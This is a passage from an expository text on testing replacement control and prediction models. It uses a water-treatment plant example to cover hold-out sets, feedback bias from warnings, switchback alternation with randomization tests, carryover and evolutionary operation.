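Old records may help fill the gap. For example, if the river was muddy for 1,000 hours, and the dose was 4 units in 900 of them and 5 units in the other 100, the staff can look at those 100 hours to see what the higher dose did. The comparison is fair if the old model chose between the doses at random. But if an operator chose 5 units by hand whenever the water smelled bad, the higher dose will look harmful because it was used on worse water.

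If the old model always chose 4 units in muddy water, the records contain no data on 5 units in those conditions, and ten more years of the same logs would not help. The logs of the building-cooling trial in the next section had this fault. A simulator or a statistical model fitted to the logs will still produce an answer for 5 units, but that answer comes from its assumptions. The staff should list the new model's proposed doses and mark those with no close match in the records for similar conditions. If most of the new model's expected benefit comes from marked doses, they have learned very little from the replay.

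*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in the systems that online shops use to block fraud. The shop eventually learns whether an approved purchase was fraudulent, but it never finds out about a blocked one. So if the new model would approve a purchase that the old model blocked, that disagreement has no label. Spending more on labeling can't produce one because the purchase never took place, whereas an algae image can still be examined and labeled later.

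One remedy is to approve a random share of purchases whatever the model recommends, though Tax and colleagues point out that the shop then has to let some fraud through on purpose. It can reduce the cost by favoring purchases where a mistake would lose little money or where the model is especially unsure. Online shops can absorb such losses, but a water plant can't try a random dose in muddy water unless it already knows the dose is safe.

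### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

Complete records can also mislead. Suppose a hospital's old model warns doctors about patients who are likely to deteriorate. Among 100 patients of a certain type, 40 would deteriorate without treatment. The old model correctly puts their risk at 40% and warns the doctors about each of them. The doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 expected cases, so the records show only 10 deteriorations.

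The hospital then retrains the model on those records, and the new model estimates the risk for such patients at 10%. If the hospital sends warnings only above 20%, the doctors will get no warning and will not give the extra treatment, so 40 of the next 100 such patients will deteriorate instead of 10.

The new model would have passed every test in this section. A standard score for risk forecasts is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). On these records the old model scores 0.10 × 0.6² + 0.90 × 0.4² = 0.18, and the new one scores 0.10 × 0.9² + 0.90 × 0.1² = 0.09, half the error. If a warning counts as a prediction of deterioration, the models disagree on all 100 patients, and the new one is scored as right on 90 of them. The paired test then gives (90 − 10) / √100 = 8, a far stronger result than the 2.8 in the algae example. More data would only make the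 staff more confident in the wrong answer. Shadow running gives the same result, because the old model's warnings are still preventing harm while the new one runs silently.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyze this problem in general in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. In one of their examples, a vaccination program works so well that the disease no longer looks like a threat, and stopping vaccination appears justified. In another, doctors learn from a model that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so they take patients off it. Admissions fall, and a model retrained on the resulting data underestimates the drug's danger.

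Liley and colleagues also show that repeated retraining of this kind can make the predicted risk alternate between two values. In the hospital example, the new model gives no warning, so its records would show a 40% risk. The next version would therefore start warning again, and the one after that would stop. The predicted risk can also settle at a value that accounts for its own effect, but this doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A settled score might be 30%, which would prompt a milder treatment that leaves the patient's risk at 30%. The score would then be accurate, but the patient would be worse off than with full treatment.

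Recording every treatment is only of limited help. In a hospital, a doctor's decision rests partly on the score and partly on how the patient looks, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it is hard to say afterward how much was due to each. They also reject using patients who received a score but no treatment. Doctors tend not to treat patients who seem well, so this group would make the risk look too low. At the example plant, the log records the dose the model set, but if the old model raised the dose every time it predicted a breach, the log has no cases that show what would have happened without the increase.

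### Holding some cases out

The usual solution is a *hold-out set*, a randomly chosen group of patients whose model scores nobody sees. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the model, and the engineers retrain only on their records. Because the scores didn't affect treatment, these records preserve the true relation between a patient's condition and the risk.

Everyone else gains from the better model, and those held out lose the benefit of the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost for *N* patients, of whom *n* are held out, as

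*k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

Here *k*₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a patient who gets a score from a model trained on *n* held-out patients. A larger hold-out set lowers *k*₂ but leaves more patients without a score, at an average cost of *k*₁ each. One application was a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that doctors can often prevent with aspirin. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies between updates, the best hold-out size was about 10,271, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same total cost.

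The argument depends heavily on population size. About 10,000 people bear a small extra risk, and about 390,000 benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails where even one case without a score is unacceptable, which amounts to an infinite *k*₁. They consider hold-outs easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care often works well without a score.

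In the hospital example, a hold-out set would expose the error quickly. If the hospital withheld the warnings for 20 randomly chosen patients and concluded that the risk was high when at least 5 of them deteriorated, it could tell a 40% risk from a 10% risk with only about a 5% chance of error either way. But about 8 of the 20 would deteriorate instead of 2, so about six more patients would come to serious harm for information that the hospital's records from before it had any model might already have contained.

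Chislett, Aslett and colleagues support hold-out sets in general but accept that they may be unjustifiable when the people in them could come to harm, even if those people volunteer (*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, 2024). Volunteers also differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may not suit everyone else. Choosing whole hospitals at random instead of individual patients keeps care consistent within each hospital, but it makes a patient's care depend on where they live and requires many hospitals.

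A single deployment usually can't meet these conditions. The example plant has one stream of water, and everyone drinks it, so the staff could only hold out periods of time. Turning off the warnings for a random week would put every household at risk, and serious breaches are so rare that the staff would almost certainly learn nothing about them in that week.

The staff can still check for the problem before the new model takes over. They should find every case where the old model gave a warning and the new one did not, and ask someone who knows the process whether the danger was real when the warning came, before anyone acted on it. In the hospital, that means looking at the patient's blood pressure and test results at that moment and ignoring how the patient fared later. If the answer is unclear, the hospital can use the new model for other purposes and keep the old model's warnings switched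 on. This will cause some unnecessary treatment, but patients won't lose warnings just because earlier warnings led to successful treatment.

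## Switching back and forth between the old and the new model

The staff can only find out how a whole day of the new model's decisions affects the water by letting it control the pumps. The example plant can't run both models at once, but if the effects of a dose fade quickly, it can alternate between them and repeat the comparison many times.

### Reversals in psychology and medicine

Psychologists have long tested treatments on one person this way. In an *ABAB* or *reversal* design, the researcher measures a baseline phase (A), introduces the treatment (B), withdraws it, and introduces it again. If the person's behavior changes in the expected direction all three times, any rival explanation would have to start, stop and start again on the same dates. A dry spell could easily coincide with one handover at the plant, but probably not with three. In Holland's example, even a flickering light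 would be convincing if it went on and off with the switch twenty times.

Doctors use *N-of-1 trials*, in which one patient takes two treatments over repeated periods in random order. Daza notes that they are common for chronic conditions where patients differ so much that an average is little help in treating one of them. Researchers typically analyze one measurement per period in these trials, whereas a single-case experiment in psychology usually has only two to four phases, with several measurements in each.

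Engineers call this kind of experiment a *switchback*. Early versions, around 1940, alternated the diets of dairy cows because milk yield varies so much from cow to cow (Hu and Wager, 2026, *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*). Online companies now switch whole cities between treatments. If a ride-hailing company tried new prices on half of its drivers, their behavior would affect the other half, so *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) treats the city as a single unit.

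### Drawing up the schedule

The staff first choose the length of a *block*, the stretch of time for which one model is in use. They group the blocks in pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which model goes first. If one model's effects last into the next block, they discard the data from the start of each block, called the *burn-in* period. Finally, they compare the two models' results within each pair.

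If six blocks, three for each model, are put in random order, one of the 20 possible orders runs the old model three times and then the new model three times. Any upward trend would then look like an improvement. Grouping the blocks into pairs, with each model run once per pair in random order, prevents this and leaves eight possible orders. A rule that neither model may run more than twice in a row also prevents it and leaves 14. Michiels, Heyvaert and Onghena (2017) list both alternatives in *The conditional power of randomization tests for single-case effect sizes*.

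The schedule should also account for regular cycles. Xiong, Chin and Taylor (2024), in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, tried different schedules on historical data from a ride-sharing platform. Balancing the times of day and days of the week between the two versions improved accuracy the most. The average block length mattered less, and the exact switching times least. If a factory upstream pollutes the river every Monday, the staff at the plant can reject any randomly drawn schedule that gives one model far more Mondays than the other. They have to set that rule beforehand and apply it again in the analysis.

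### A test based on the coin tosses

A *randomization test* compares the observed result with the results that the other possible orders would have given. Suppose the staff run three pairs of blocks, and the coin puts the new model first in pairs 1 and 3 and second in pair 2. The index is higher under the new model by 6, 2 and 7 points, an average of 5.

If the model makes no difference at all, the index would have been the same on every day whichever one was running. Reversing the order in pair 1 would then only swap the labels, and the difference of +6 would become −6. The staff can therefore work out the result for all eight orders:

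| Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Average difference (new − old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| new, old | old, new | new, old | +5.0 (the actual order) |
| new, old | old, new | old, new | +0.3 |
| new, old | new, old | new, old | +3.7 |
| new, old | new, old | old, new | −1.0 |
| old, new | old, new | new, old | +1.0 |
| old, new | old, new | old, new | −3.7 |
| old, new | new, old | new, old | −0.3 |
| old, new | new, old | old, new | −5.0 |

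Two of the eight results are at least 5 points from zero, so the p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. Three pairs can't give a lower p-value, however good the new model is. With *n* pairs the lowest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.063 for five pairs and 0.031 for six, so the staff need at least six pairs to reach the usual 5% threshold. Michiels and colleagues recommend at least 20 measurement occasions for adequate statistical power. With 30 pairs there are about a billion possible orders, and the software can compare the actual result with the results from a few thousand orders picked at random.

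The test needs no assumption about the shape of the noise or how long a bad run lasts, because its p-value comes from the coin tosses. To check the margin from the written plan, the staff add 5 points to each day's result under the new model and repeat the test. If the new model is then significantly better than the old one, without the added points it is at most 5 points worse.

Measuring more often doesn't increase the number of random assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests two fares on 20,000 requests. The company randomly picks one fare for each block of 1,000 requests, so the experiment has only 20 random assignments. For the same reason, recording the plant's index every minute would not help much.

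### How many days alternation takes

The sample-size formula above requires the true difference to be 2.80 standard errors. For a difference of 5 points, the standard error must be 5 / 2.80 = 1.79 points, so the variance of the estimate must be 3.19. The day counts below are totals for both models, so two unbroken periods of 190 days count as 380 days.

Under *strict daily alternation*, the models take turns, one day each. Over *N* days, each model runs for *N*/2, and if the days were independent, the variance of the difference would be 2 × 100 / (*N*/2) = 400/*N*. Autocorrelation triples the variance in a long unbroken period, but under alternation neighboring days belong to different models, so what those days share cancels in the difference. The correlations enter with alternating signs, and the multiplier is 1 + 2 × (−0.5 + 0.25 − 0.125 + …) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. This makes the variance 133/*N*,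 and reducing it to 3.19 takes 133 / 3.19, or about 42 days.

With randomized pairs of days, the difference between the two neighboring days in a pair has a variance of 2 × 100 × (1 − 0.5) = 100. The order within each pair is random, so correlations between pairs cancel on average. The staff need 100 / 3.19 = 31.4 pairs, or about 63 days.

In this design, a separate coin toss each day decides which model runs. Neighboring days are as likely to have the same model as different ones, so on average autocorrelation neither raises nor lowers the variance. The variance is 400/*N*, and the trial takes 126 days.

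In *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments*, Wen, Shi and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion for a wide range of more complicated estimators. When carryover is weak and neighboring errors are positively correlated, frequent switching gives more precise estimates. When the errors are uncorrelated, the switching frequency makes no difference in a large enough experiment. When they are mostly negatively correlated, longer blocks are better.

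Strict alternation is the fastest design, although its figure of 42 days depends on the assumed autocorrelation. It has only two possible orders, so a randomization test is useless. Anything that happens every second day, such as rinsing a filter, would also always fall on the same model's days. Randomized pairs avoid both problems but take 21 days longer.

The advantage of pairs over separate draws is less certain in practice. In the simulations by Michiels and colleagues, pairs had slightly less power than the freer schedules, and strong autocorrelation hardly changed the results. The staff can check this for their own plant by applying each schedule to the old model's past data, adding 5 points to the days assigned to the new model, and counting how often the test finds the difference.

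### When yesterday's model affects today's result

The counts so far assume that each day's index depends only on that day's model. Suppose instead that 30% of the effect comes from the model that ran the day before, because some of that day's water is still in the tanks. Under strict daily alternation, the index on every new-model day reflects 70% new model and 30% old, and on every old-model day the reverse. The measured difference is 70% − 30% = 40% of the true one, so a true gain of 5 points is measured as 2.

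Carryover of this kind makes a bad model look safer than it is. A new model that is 8 points worse would appear to be only 3.2 points worse. A long enough trial would then wrongly show it to be within the 5-point margin, because adding days under the same schedule makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

To remove the carryover, the staff can use three-day blocks and discard the first day of each. Each model then contributes the average of two neighboring days, which has a variance of 100 × (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 75. The two averages in a pair are still slightly correlated, with a covariance of 100 × (0.5² + 2 × 0.5³ + 0.5⁴) / 4 = 14.1. The variance of their difference is 2 × (75 − 14.1) = 121.9, so the staff need 121.9 / 3.19 = 38.2 pairs. At six days per pair, that is about 230 days. Most of the increase from 63 days comes from the longer blocks, not the discarded days, since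 three-day blocks with every day kept would take about 166 days.

| Schedule | Total days | What a 5-point gain looks like with 30% carryover | Expected handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict daily alternation | 42 | 2.0 points | 41 |
| Randomized pairs of days | 63 | 2.8 points | about 47 |
| Separate coin toss every day | 126 | 3.5 points | about 63 |
| Randomized pairs of three-day blocks, first day discarded | 230 | 5.0 points | about 57 |
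| One unbroken period each | 380 | 5.0 points | 1 |

If the tanks took three days to clear, the staff could use seven-day blocks and discard the first three days of each. By the same calculation, the trial would take about 440 days. That is longer than two unbroken periods, but alternation would still spread the seasons evenly between the models.

Carryover can reverse the sign of a result. A higher fare immediately puts off some riders but gradually attracts more drivers, which shortens waiting times. Xiong and colleagues estimated how the effects of past changes on the ride-sharing platform had developed over time, and found that 68% of the effects changed sign. At the plant, a lower dose might save money on the first day but clog the filters by the fourth, and a test that switched models every day would mostly measure the saving.

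### Choosing a block length when carryover is uncertain

Bojinov and colleagues found the schedule with the smallest error under the worst possible pattern of results, when the staff know how long carryover lasts but nothing else about the noise. The staff toss a fair coin about once per carryover period, with the first and last blocks twice as long. If carryover lasts two days and the trial lasts 12, they toss the coin on days 1, 5, 7 and 9. Recording the data more often doesn't change the schedule.

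A coin toss decides which model runs in each block, so the same model often runs for several blocks in a row. The analysis uses only days when the current model has already been running for the full carryover period, which makes about half of the data after the first block usable. Tossing the coin less often would make more days usable but leave fewer independent comparisons.

In many systems carryover fades gradually and never quite reaches zero. Hu and Wager found that this kind of carryover greatly slows learning if the analyst simply compares the averages of all the data. Suppose a trial lasts *T* days in blocks of *L* days. Carryover mainly affects the start of each block, so the error it causes is proportional to 1/*L*. There are *T*/*L* blocks, so the random error is proportional to √(*L*/*T*). Longer blocks reduce the first error and increase the second. The best compromise is a block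 length proportional to *T*^(1/3), which makes the total error shrink as *T*^(−1/3). Halving the error then takes a trial eight times as long, compared with four times as long without carryover.

A burn-in period almost restores the faster rate, but only if the models differ by about as much during the discarded time as during the rest. If a plant always switches models at 8 a.m. and discards the next two hours of data, the trial provides no information about the morning peak. Hu and Wager offer a correction for schedules set by coin toss. When a toss results in the same model running for another block, there is no switch, so the analyst can keep the start of that block and give it double weight to stand in for the starts that were discarded. This nearly restores the faster rate even when the difference between the models varies over time.

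*Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) makes the length of each run random and lets the chance of a switch depend on how long the current model has been running. Frequent switching still spreads the two models more evenly over time, while longer runs give the previous model's effects more time to fade. Random run lengths would also make it harder for the plant's operators to predict the next switch.

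Carryover also complicates the randomization test. Suppose the two models perform equally well when either runs continuously, but mixing their water worsens the index. Reshuffling individual days would create sequences such as old, new, new, and nobody knows what the index would have been under them. Liu and Zhong therefore reshuffle only stretches in which one version ran throughout, and discard the first part of each. The plant's three-day blocks already meet this condition if carryover lasts no more than a day.

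Liu and Zhong also provide a test of that assumption. The staff test whether the model used more than one day ago still affects the index, then more than two days ago, and so on, stopping at the first result that is not significant. This gives a lower bound on how long carryover lasts. If the test finds carryover beyond one day, a one-day burn-in is too short. If it finds none, the trial may have been too small to detect it, so it is safer to rely on what engineers already know about how long water stays in the tanks.

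### The building-cooling trial

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented industrial example. In 2021, DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested a learned controller in the cooling plants of two sites. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

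At each site, the existing controller followed rules written by engineers. The learned controller read about 50 measurements every five minutes, predicted how much energy different settings would use, and chose among those predicted to keep the building within its limits. It had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as temperatures. Old records were a poor basis for judging the learned controller because the rule-based one had kept many settings constant.

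The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site, so both ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after every handover. They sorted the remaining hours into bands of outdoor temperature and cooling demand, compared the controllers only within the same band, and averaged the differences, weighting each band by the time spent in it. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept to the comfort limits about as well as the old one. The savings were larger in cool weather and when demand was low.

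Comparing within bands removes weather differences that alternation leaves by chance, but it works only for conditions that the controllers cannot influence. Operators at the example plant could sort days by how muddy the river was, but sorting them by how clear the treated water was would remove much of the effect they wanted to measure.

Two hours of burn-in suited most of the actions in the trial. A change in water flow, for example, takes effect within about five minutes. But the order in which the large cooling machines start can be changed only every few weeks. Luo and colleagues did not let the learned controller set that order, so the trial provides no evidence about that decision.

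The learned controller also changed during the trial. The software retrained it every day on all the data so far, and engineers fixed software faults. Its savings grew over time, which Luo and colleagues thought might be due to more training data, the fixes or cooler fall weather. The 9% and 13% savings are averages over a series of versions, so the trial did not show that any single version achieved them.

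Luo and colleagues wanted to know which of their design choices had helped, but found it infeasible to compare versions of the learned controller. Each version would have had to run long enough to meet a wide range of conditions, while sensors drifted and equipment aged. This limits what we can learn from the trial about model updates. A learned controller can differ from a set of fixed rules by 10%, but a retrained model may differ from its predecessor by 1%, and a difference one-tenth as large takes 100 times as long to detect.

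### More recent trials

Hospitals have started to alternate AI tools in the same way. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, an emergency department switched between days when the treating team saw an AI reading of each patient's heart trace and days when it did not. The analysis adjusted for the hour, the weekday, the month and how crowded the department was. It also accounted for similarities among patients treated on the same day, since they all had the same assignment. Some carryover is hard to remove from such a trial, because doctors who learn to spot a pattern from the AI can still recognize it on days when the AI is off.

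*Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* is the protocol for a trial in which three clusters of hospitals switch fracture-detection software on or off every month for six months. Only each cluster's starting state is random, and the three cannot all start in the same state, which leaves six possible allocations. A randomization test alone could not give a p-value below 1/6, so the trial has to rely on a statistical model of the outcomes.

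Sometimes the switching happens by accident. Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues (2026), in *Green AI in Industry*, studied an AI system that controls the air supply in French wastewater plants, using data from 164 of them. The system sometimes stopped working, and the plant went back to conventional control. Abitbol and colleagues used these interruptions, together with the staggered dates when plants adopted the system, to estimate that full AI control cut electricity use by 5.4%, with no loss of water quality.

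The reason for each interruption matters. Losing an internet connection is nearly random, but a manager who turns the AI off may be reacting to trouble at the plant. Abitbol and colleagues repeated the analysis without the interruptions that staff had partly caused, and the result held. A single plant would have far fewer interruptions to analyze. If its operators restored the old model whenever a storm approached, the old model would run on most of the bad days, and the new one would look better than it was.

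The same problem can arise in a planned trial when an engineer restores the old model in the middle of a block. The main analysis should still count those days under the model assigned by the coin flip. This makes the measured difference smaller, but it keeps the engineers' decisions from biasing the comparison. The staff should also report how often this happened, because if they keep having to remove the new model, the trial has not shown that it can run the plant.

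Without alternation, the staff have to estimate what the old model would have done. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a building where engineers fitted a statistical model to daily energy use under the old controller. They used it to predict how much energy the building would have used under that controller on the days the new one ran, and counted the difference between predicted and actual use as the saving. This avoids handovers, but if occupancy changes in a way that the statistical model doesn't include, the resulting change in energy use will look like a saving or a loss from the new controller.

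### When alternation is unsafe or misleading

Alternation fails if one model leaves lasting damage. Suppose the new model's doses slowly kill the bacteria in a biological filter. The water then gets worse under both models, and the difference between them stays small. A burn-in of a day or a week would not help, because the bacteria take months to grow back. The staff should also plot the index over time for each model. If both decline together, they should stop the trial, even if the comparison shows no difference. Lasting benefits cause the same problem. Daza points out that psychologists and educators often can't reverse a treatment because people don't unlearn a skill. Similarly, operators who learn a better routine under one model will keep using it under the other.

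People may also need time to adjust after each switch. Operators who have worked with the old model for years know when to distrust it, and in three-day blocks they may never get to know the new one. The trial would then measure how the new model performs with inexperienced operators, which could be much worse than how it performs after a permanent switch. If staff need weeks to adjust, the blocks have to last months. Frequent switching can also be dangerous, because a nurse who has come to rely on an automatic warning may wait for it on a day when the software is off.

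Operators who know the schedule can also distort the results before a handover. If they distrust the new model, they may fill the clean-water reservoir the evening before it takes over, which raises costs under the old model and makes the next day easier under the new one. Liu and Zhong call this *anticipation* and provide a test for it. The plant can reduce it by announcing each handover as late as safety allows, but the engineer on duty must always know which model is running.

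The handover may be the most dangerous moment. If the two models set different doses, the pumps may jump from one to the other, and a model that takes over mid-storm must handle conditions it did not create. Suppose each handover at the example plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious breach, the same as the chance of a breach on an ordinary day. The 57 handovers in the 230-day schedule would then add a risk of about 5.5%, on top of the 21% chance of a breach over that period without any handovers. A single permanent switch would add only 0.1%.

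The comparison would not reveal this risk, because the harm would fall in the first day of a block, which the staff discard. They should leave those days out of the average index but include them in every count of harm. They can also hand over only in calm conditions and change the dose gradually. If a handover is still much more dangerous than an ordinary day, as it could be in a reactor or a ventilator, they should not alternate the models.

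## Changing the model by small steps: evolutionary operation

Alternation gives the new model full control for days at a time. If that is too dangerous, the staff can change the process slightly, measure the effect, and take another small step if the result is good. Chemical plants have had a formal method for this, called evolutionary operation, since the 1950s.

The statistician George Box wrote *Evolutionary Operation* (1957) in response to a shortage of technical staff, which limited how fast factories could improve. He argued that a factory should produce both a product and information about how to improve it, and that the factory's own operators could collect that information during normal production.

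The settings that work best in a laboratory are often wrong for the full-size plant. Rutten (2015), in *Methods For Online Sequential Process Improvement*, explains that ordinary industrial experiments are a poor way to correct them because they make large changes so that the effects are easy to see, which leaves some of the product unfit to sell. Box's changes are small enough to keep the product within its specification, and operators repeat them until the effect stands out from the noise. The name "evolutionary operation" comes from a comparison with evolution, in which small variations arise and the unfavorable ones disappear.

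### Cycles, phases and moves

With two settings, operators start from the best values they know, the *center*, and choose a slightly lower and a slightly higher value for each setting. The four combinations of these values form a small square around the center. One run at each of the five points is a *cycle*. Operators repeat the cycle and average the results for each point. The *phase* ends when they are ready to decide where to go next.

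If a setting has a clear effect, operators move the center in the better direction and start a new phase there. If neither setting has a clear effect, they can run more cycles, try larger changes, study other settings or stop. Box gave no formula for this decision and left it to a committee of plant staff, managers and a statistician. According to Rutten, formal rules appeared only after more than 30 years. Under those rules, operators raise any setting with a significant positive effect and lower any with a significant negative one. If no setting has an effect but the center does significantly better than the corners, they have reached a peak.

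A committee can use knowledge that a formula leaves out, but for a high-stakes system, the written plan should specify the number of cycles and the rule for moving.

### One phase at the example plant

The example plant now mixes the two models' recommendations. The first setting is the new model's share of the dose. The second is a safety allowance, a little extra chemical that the plant adds in case the river is dirtier than the sensors show. The staff run each combination for one day, in a new random order every cycle, and after 16 cycles (80 days) they have these averages:

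| Point | New model's share | Safety allowance | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-low | 10% | 8% | 100 |
| High-low | 30% | 8% | 106 |
| Low-high | 10% | 12% | 101 |
| High-high | 30% | 12% | 109 |
| Center | 20% | 10% | 104 |

The effect of a setting is the average of the two corners where it is high minus the average of the two where it is low:

- Share: (106 + 109) / 2 − (100 + 101) / 2 = 7
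- Allowance: (101 + 109) / 2 − (100 + 106) / 2 = 2

Every corner run counts toward both effects, so studying two settings takes no longer than studying one. The corners also show whether the effect of one setting depends on the other. Raising the share gains 8 points when the allowance is high and 6 when it is low. Half the difference between these gains, here 1 point, is the *interaction*.

The index has a standard deviation of 10, so each corner average has a variance of 100 / 16 = 6.25 if the days are independent. Each effect adds or subtracts half of each of the four averages, so its variance is 4 × (1/2)² × 6.25 = 6.25 and its standard error is 2.5. The effect of the share is 2.8 standard errors from zero, beyond the usual threshold of 1.96. The effects of the allowance and the interaction are 0.8 and 0.4 standard errors from zero. The staff therefore move the center to a share of 30%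 and leave the allowance at 10%.

The high-high corner has the best average, but that isn't enough reason to adopt it. Its 3-point lead over the high-low corner could easily be luck, because the difference has a standard error of √(6.25 + 6.25), or about 3.5 points.

The center runs are used to check for *curvature*, the average of the four corners minus the center. A clearly negative value would mean that the center was near a peak. Here the curvature is 104 − 104 = 0. The corner average uses 64 runs and the center average uses 16, so the variance of the difference is 100/64 + 100/16 = 7.8 and the standard error is 2.8. There is no sign of a peak here, but 80 days of data could not rule out a curvature of up to about 5 points in either direction.

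### The price of small steps

After *n* cycles, each estimated effect has a variance of 100 / *n*. For 80% power, the true effect must again equal 2.80 standard errors, so detecting an effect of 5 points takes 7.84 × 100 / 25 = 31.4, rounded up to 32 cycles. At five runs per cycle, that is 160 days. If the staff halve their steps and the effect shrinks to 2.5 points, they need 126 cycles, or 630 days.

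These figures treat the days as independent. With a random order in each cycle, the plant's autocorrelation helps, as it does with randomized pairs. Two days in the same cycle have an average correlation of about 0.31, which lowers the variance of an effect by 31%, so 22 cycles (110 days) would be enough for 5 points. But if carryover requires three-day blocks, the 22 cycles take 330 days.

In Rutten's computer simulations of a noisy process with two settings, smaller steps took many more measurements to reach the region of the optimum. The median was 60 measurements for steps of 10% of each setting's range, 172 for steps of 5%, and 5,416 for steps of 1%.

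Small steps are a slow way to test the replacement of a whole model. The 7-point gain in the worked phase is far more than most staff could expect from such a small step. If a complete switch would change the index by 5 points, and the effect is proportional to the new model's share, then raising that share from 10% to 30% changes the index by 1 point. An effect one-fifth as large takes 25 times as long to detect, which is about 2,700 days, or seven and a half years. Alternating the models in randomized pairs of days would take 63 days, so it is much faster when full switches are safe.

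Small steps limit the harm on any one day but can increase the total. If the new model is 5 points worse and has an average share of 20%, the plant loses 1 point a day, or about 2,700 points over those seven and a half years. The alternating trial would lose 5 points on about half of its 63 days, or roughly 158 points. Small steps are worth using mainly when harm grows faster than the share, as with a chemical that is harmless slightly above the right dose and poisonous far above it.

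### Turning a new model into an adjustable setting

Evolutionary operation, or *EVOP*, needs something that operators can change gradually, such as a temperature. Replacing a network with a retrained one is an abrupt change, because the two can differ in millions of internal values. Averaging those values doesn't reliably produce a halfway version, since the averaged network can perform worse than both originals even when both are good.

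Blending the outputs does create a gradual setting. If the old model recommends 4 units and the new one 5, a 20% share for the new model gives 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2 units. Another option is to limit the new model's authority, for example by letting it change the old model's dose by at most 5%. (The hard limits on the dose still apply in either case.)

The 20% share tests every disagreement between the models at a fifth of its size, while the 5% cap tests small disagreements in full and large ones hardly at all. When the old model recommends 4.0 units and the new one 4.1, the share gives 4.02 and the cap allows the full 4.1. When they recommend 4 and 6, the share gives 4.4 and the cap 4.2. If the new model differs from the old one mostly during storms, a good result under the cap provides almost no evidence about storms.

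A mixture of two safe actions can also be unsafe. If one model would steer a vehicle to the left of an obstacle and the other would steer to the right, averaging the two would steer it straight into the obstacle. This can't happen when the action is a single dose and any dose between 3 and 6 units is safe, because a mixture of two safe doses is also between 3 and 6 units. A set of safe actions is called *convex* if everything between any two of them is also safe.

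Blending the two models' actions often fails when several settings are linked. In a storm, the old model might close the river intake and supply the town from the reservoir, while the new model leaves the intake open and doubles the dose. Either plan works, but a 50% blend leaves the intake half open and raises the dose by only half, so the muddy water that comes in gets too little chemical. The staff should check the blended actions in simulation as well as those of each model. They can avoid blending by letting one model handle each storm from start to finish and gradually giving the new model more of the storms, but then the new model has full control in every storm it handles.

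Yes-or-no decisions cause a different problem. At the hospital with the 20% warning threshold, the change is gradual overall but abrupt for each patient. If the old model puts a patient's risk at 30% and the new one puts it at 10%, the blended risk is 26% when the new model's share is 20%, and 18% when its share is 60%. The warning disappears as soon as the share reaches 50%.

Even when every blend is safe, a gain at a small share is weak evidence for a complete replacement. Averaging two models can cancel some of their errors, so a worse model can still improve the mixture. Suppose the two models' dosing errors are independent, and the new model's have twice the variance of the old one's. The variance of the blended error is then the old model's variance multiplied by (1 − *w*)² + 2*w*², where *w* is the new model's share. It is lowest at a share of one-third, where it is a third below the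 old model's. Above two-thirds, the blend is worse than the old model. If staff saw the index rise as the share went from 10% to 30% and then switched completely, they would end up with twice the old model's error variance.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A 20% share might lower the index even though the new model would do better alone, for instance if the new model corrects the dose in steps and the plant carries out only a fifth of each step. Staff making small changes would then go back to the old model. Rutten notes that such methods can get stuck on a minor peak close to where they start, and the chapter *Evolutionary Operation* in *Statistical Methods for Quality Improvement* describes EVOP as less than true optimization. EVOP can find a better blend nearby, but a plant that wants to retire the old model still has to test the new one alone.

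### Why a weak test can be enough

An individual step of EVOP doesn't need the high statistical power that a trial needs when it will decide a permanent replacement, because the next phase can correct a bad step. In *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, Box objected to users of significance tests who behave as if they had to make an irrevocable decision after the first experiment and as if there were no penalty for being too cautious.

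The example plant's figures show why caution has a price. For a setting with a true effect of 5 points, and treating the days as independent, the length of the phase makes this difference:

| Cycles per phase | Days per phase | Chance of moving the right way | Average days per correct move | Chance of moving the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 160 | 81% | 198 | about 1 in a million |
| 16 | 80 | 52% | 155 | about 1 in 27,000 |
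| 8 | 40 | 29% | 137 | about 1 in 2,700 |

The calculation assumes that the staff start again with fresh data after an unclear phase. A weak test usually leaves the center where it is and very rarely moves it in the wrong direction, so the plant improves faster with short phases. But short phases also give settings with no effect more chances to move by accident, which happens to each in about one phase in 20.

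Rutten's simulations support this. A power of only 0.2 could produce good improvement, and low power often improved the process faster than high power. The best power rose with the number of settings, but its exact value mattered little when there were many settings. Rutten recommends low power for processes that drift or give few measurements, and higher power for stable processes with frequent measurements. This part of the work simulated a uniform slope with independent noise, which is a much easier case than a river.

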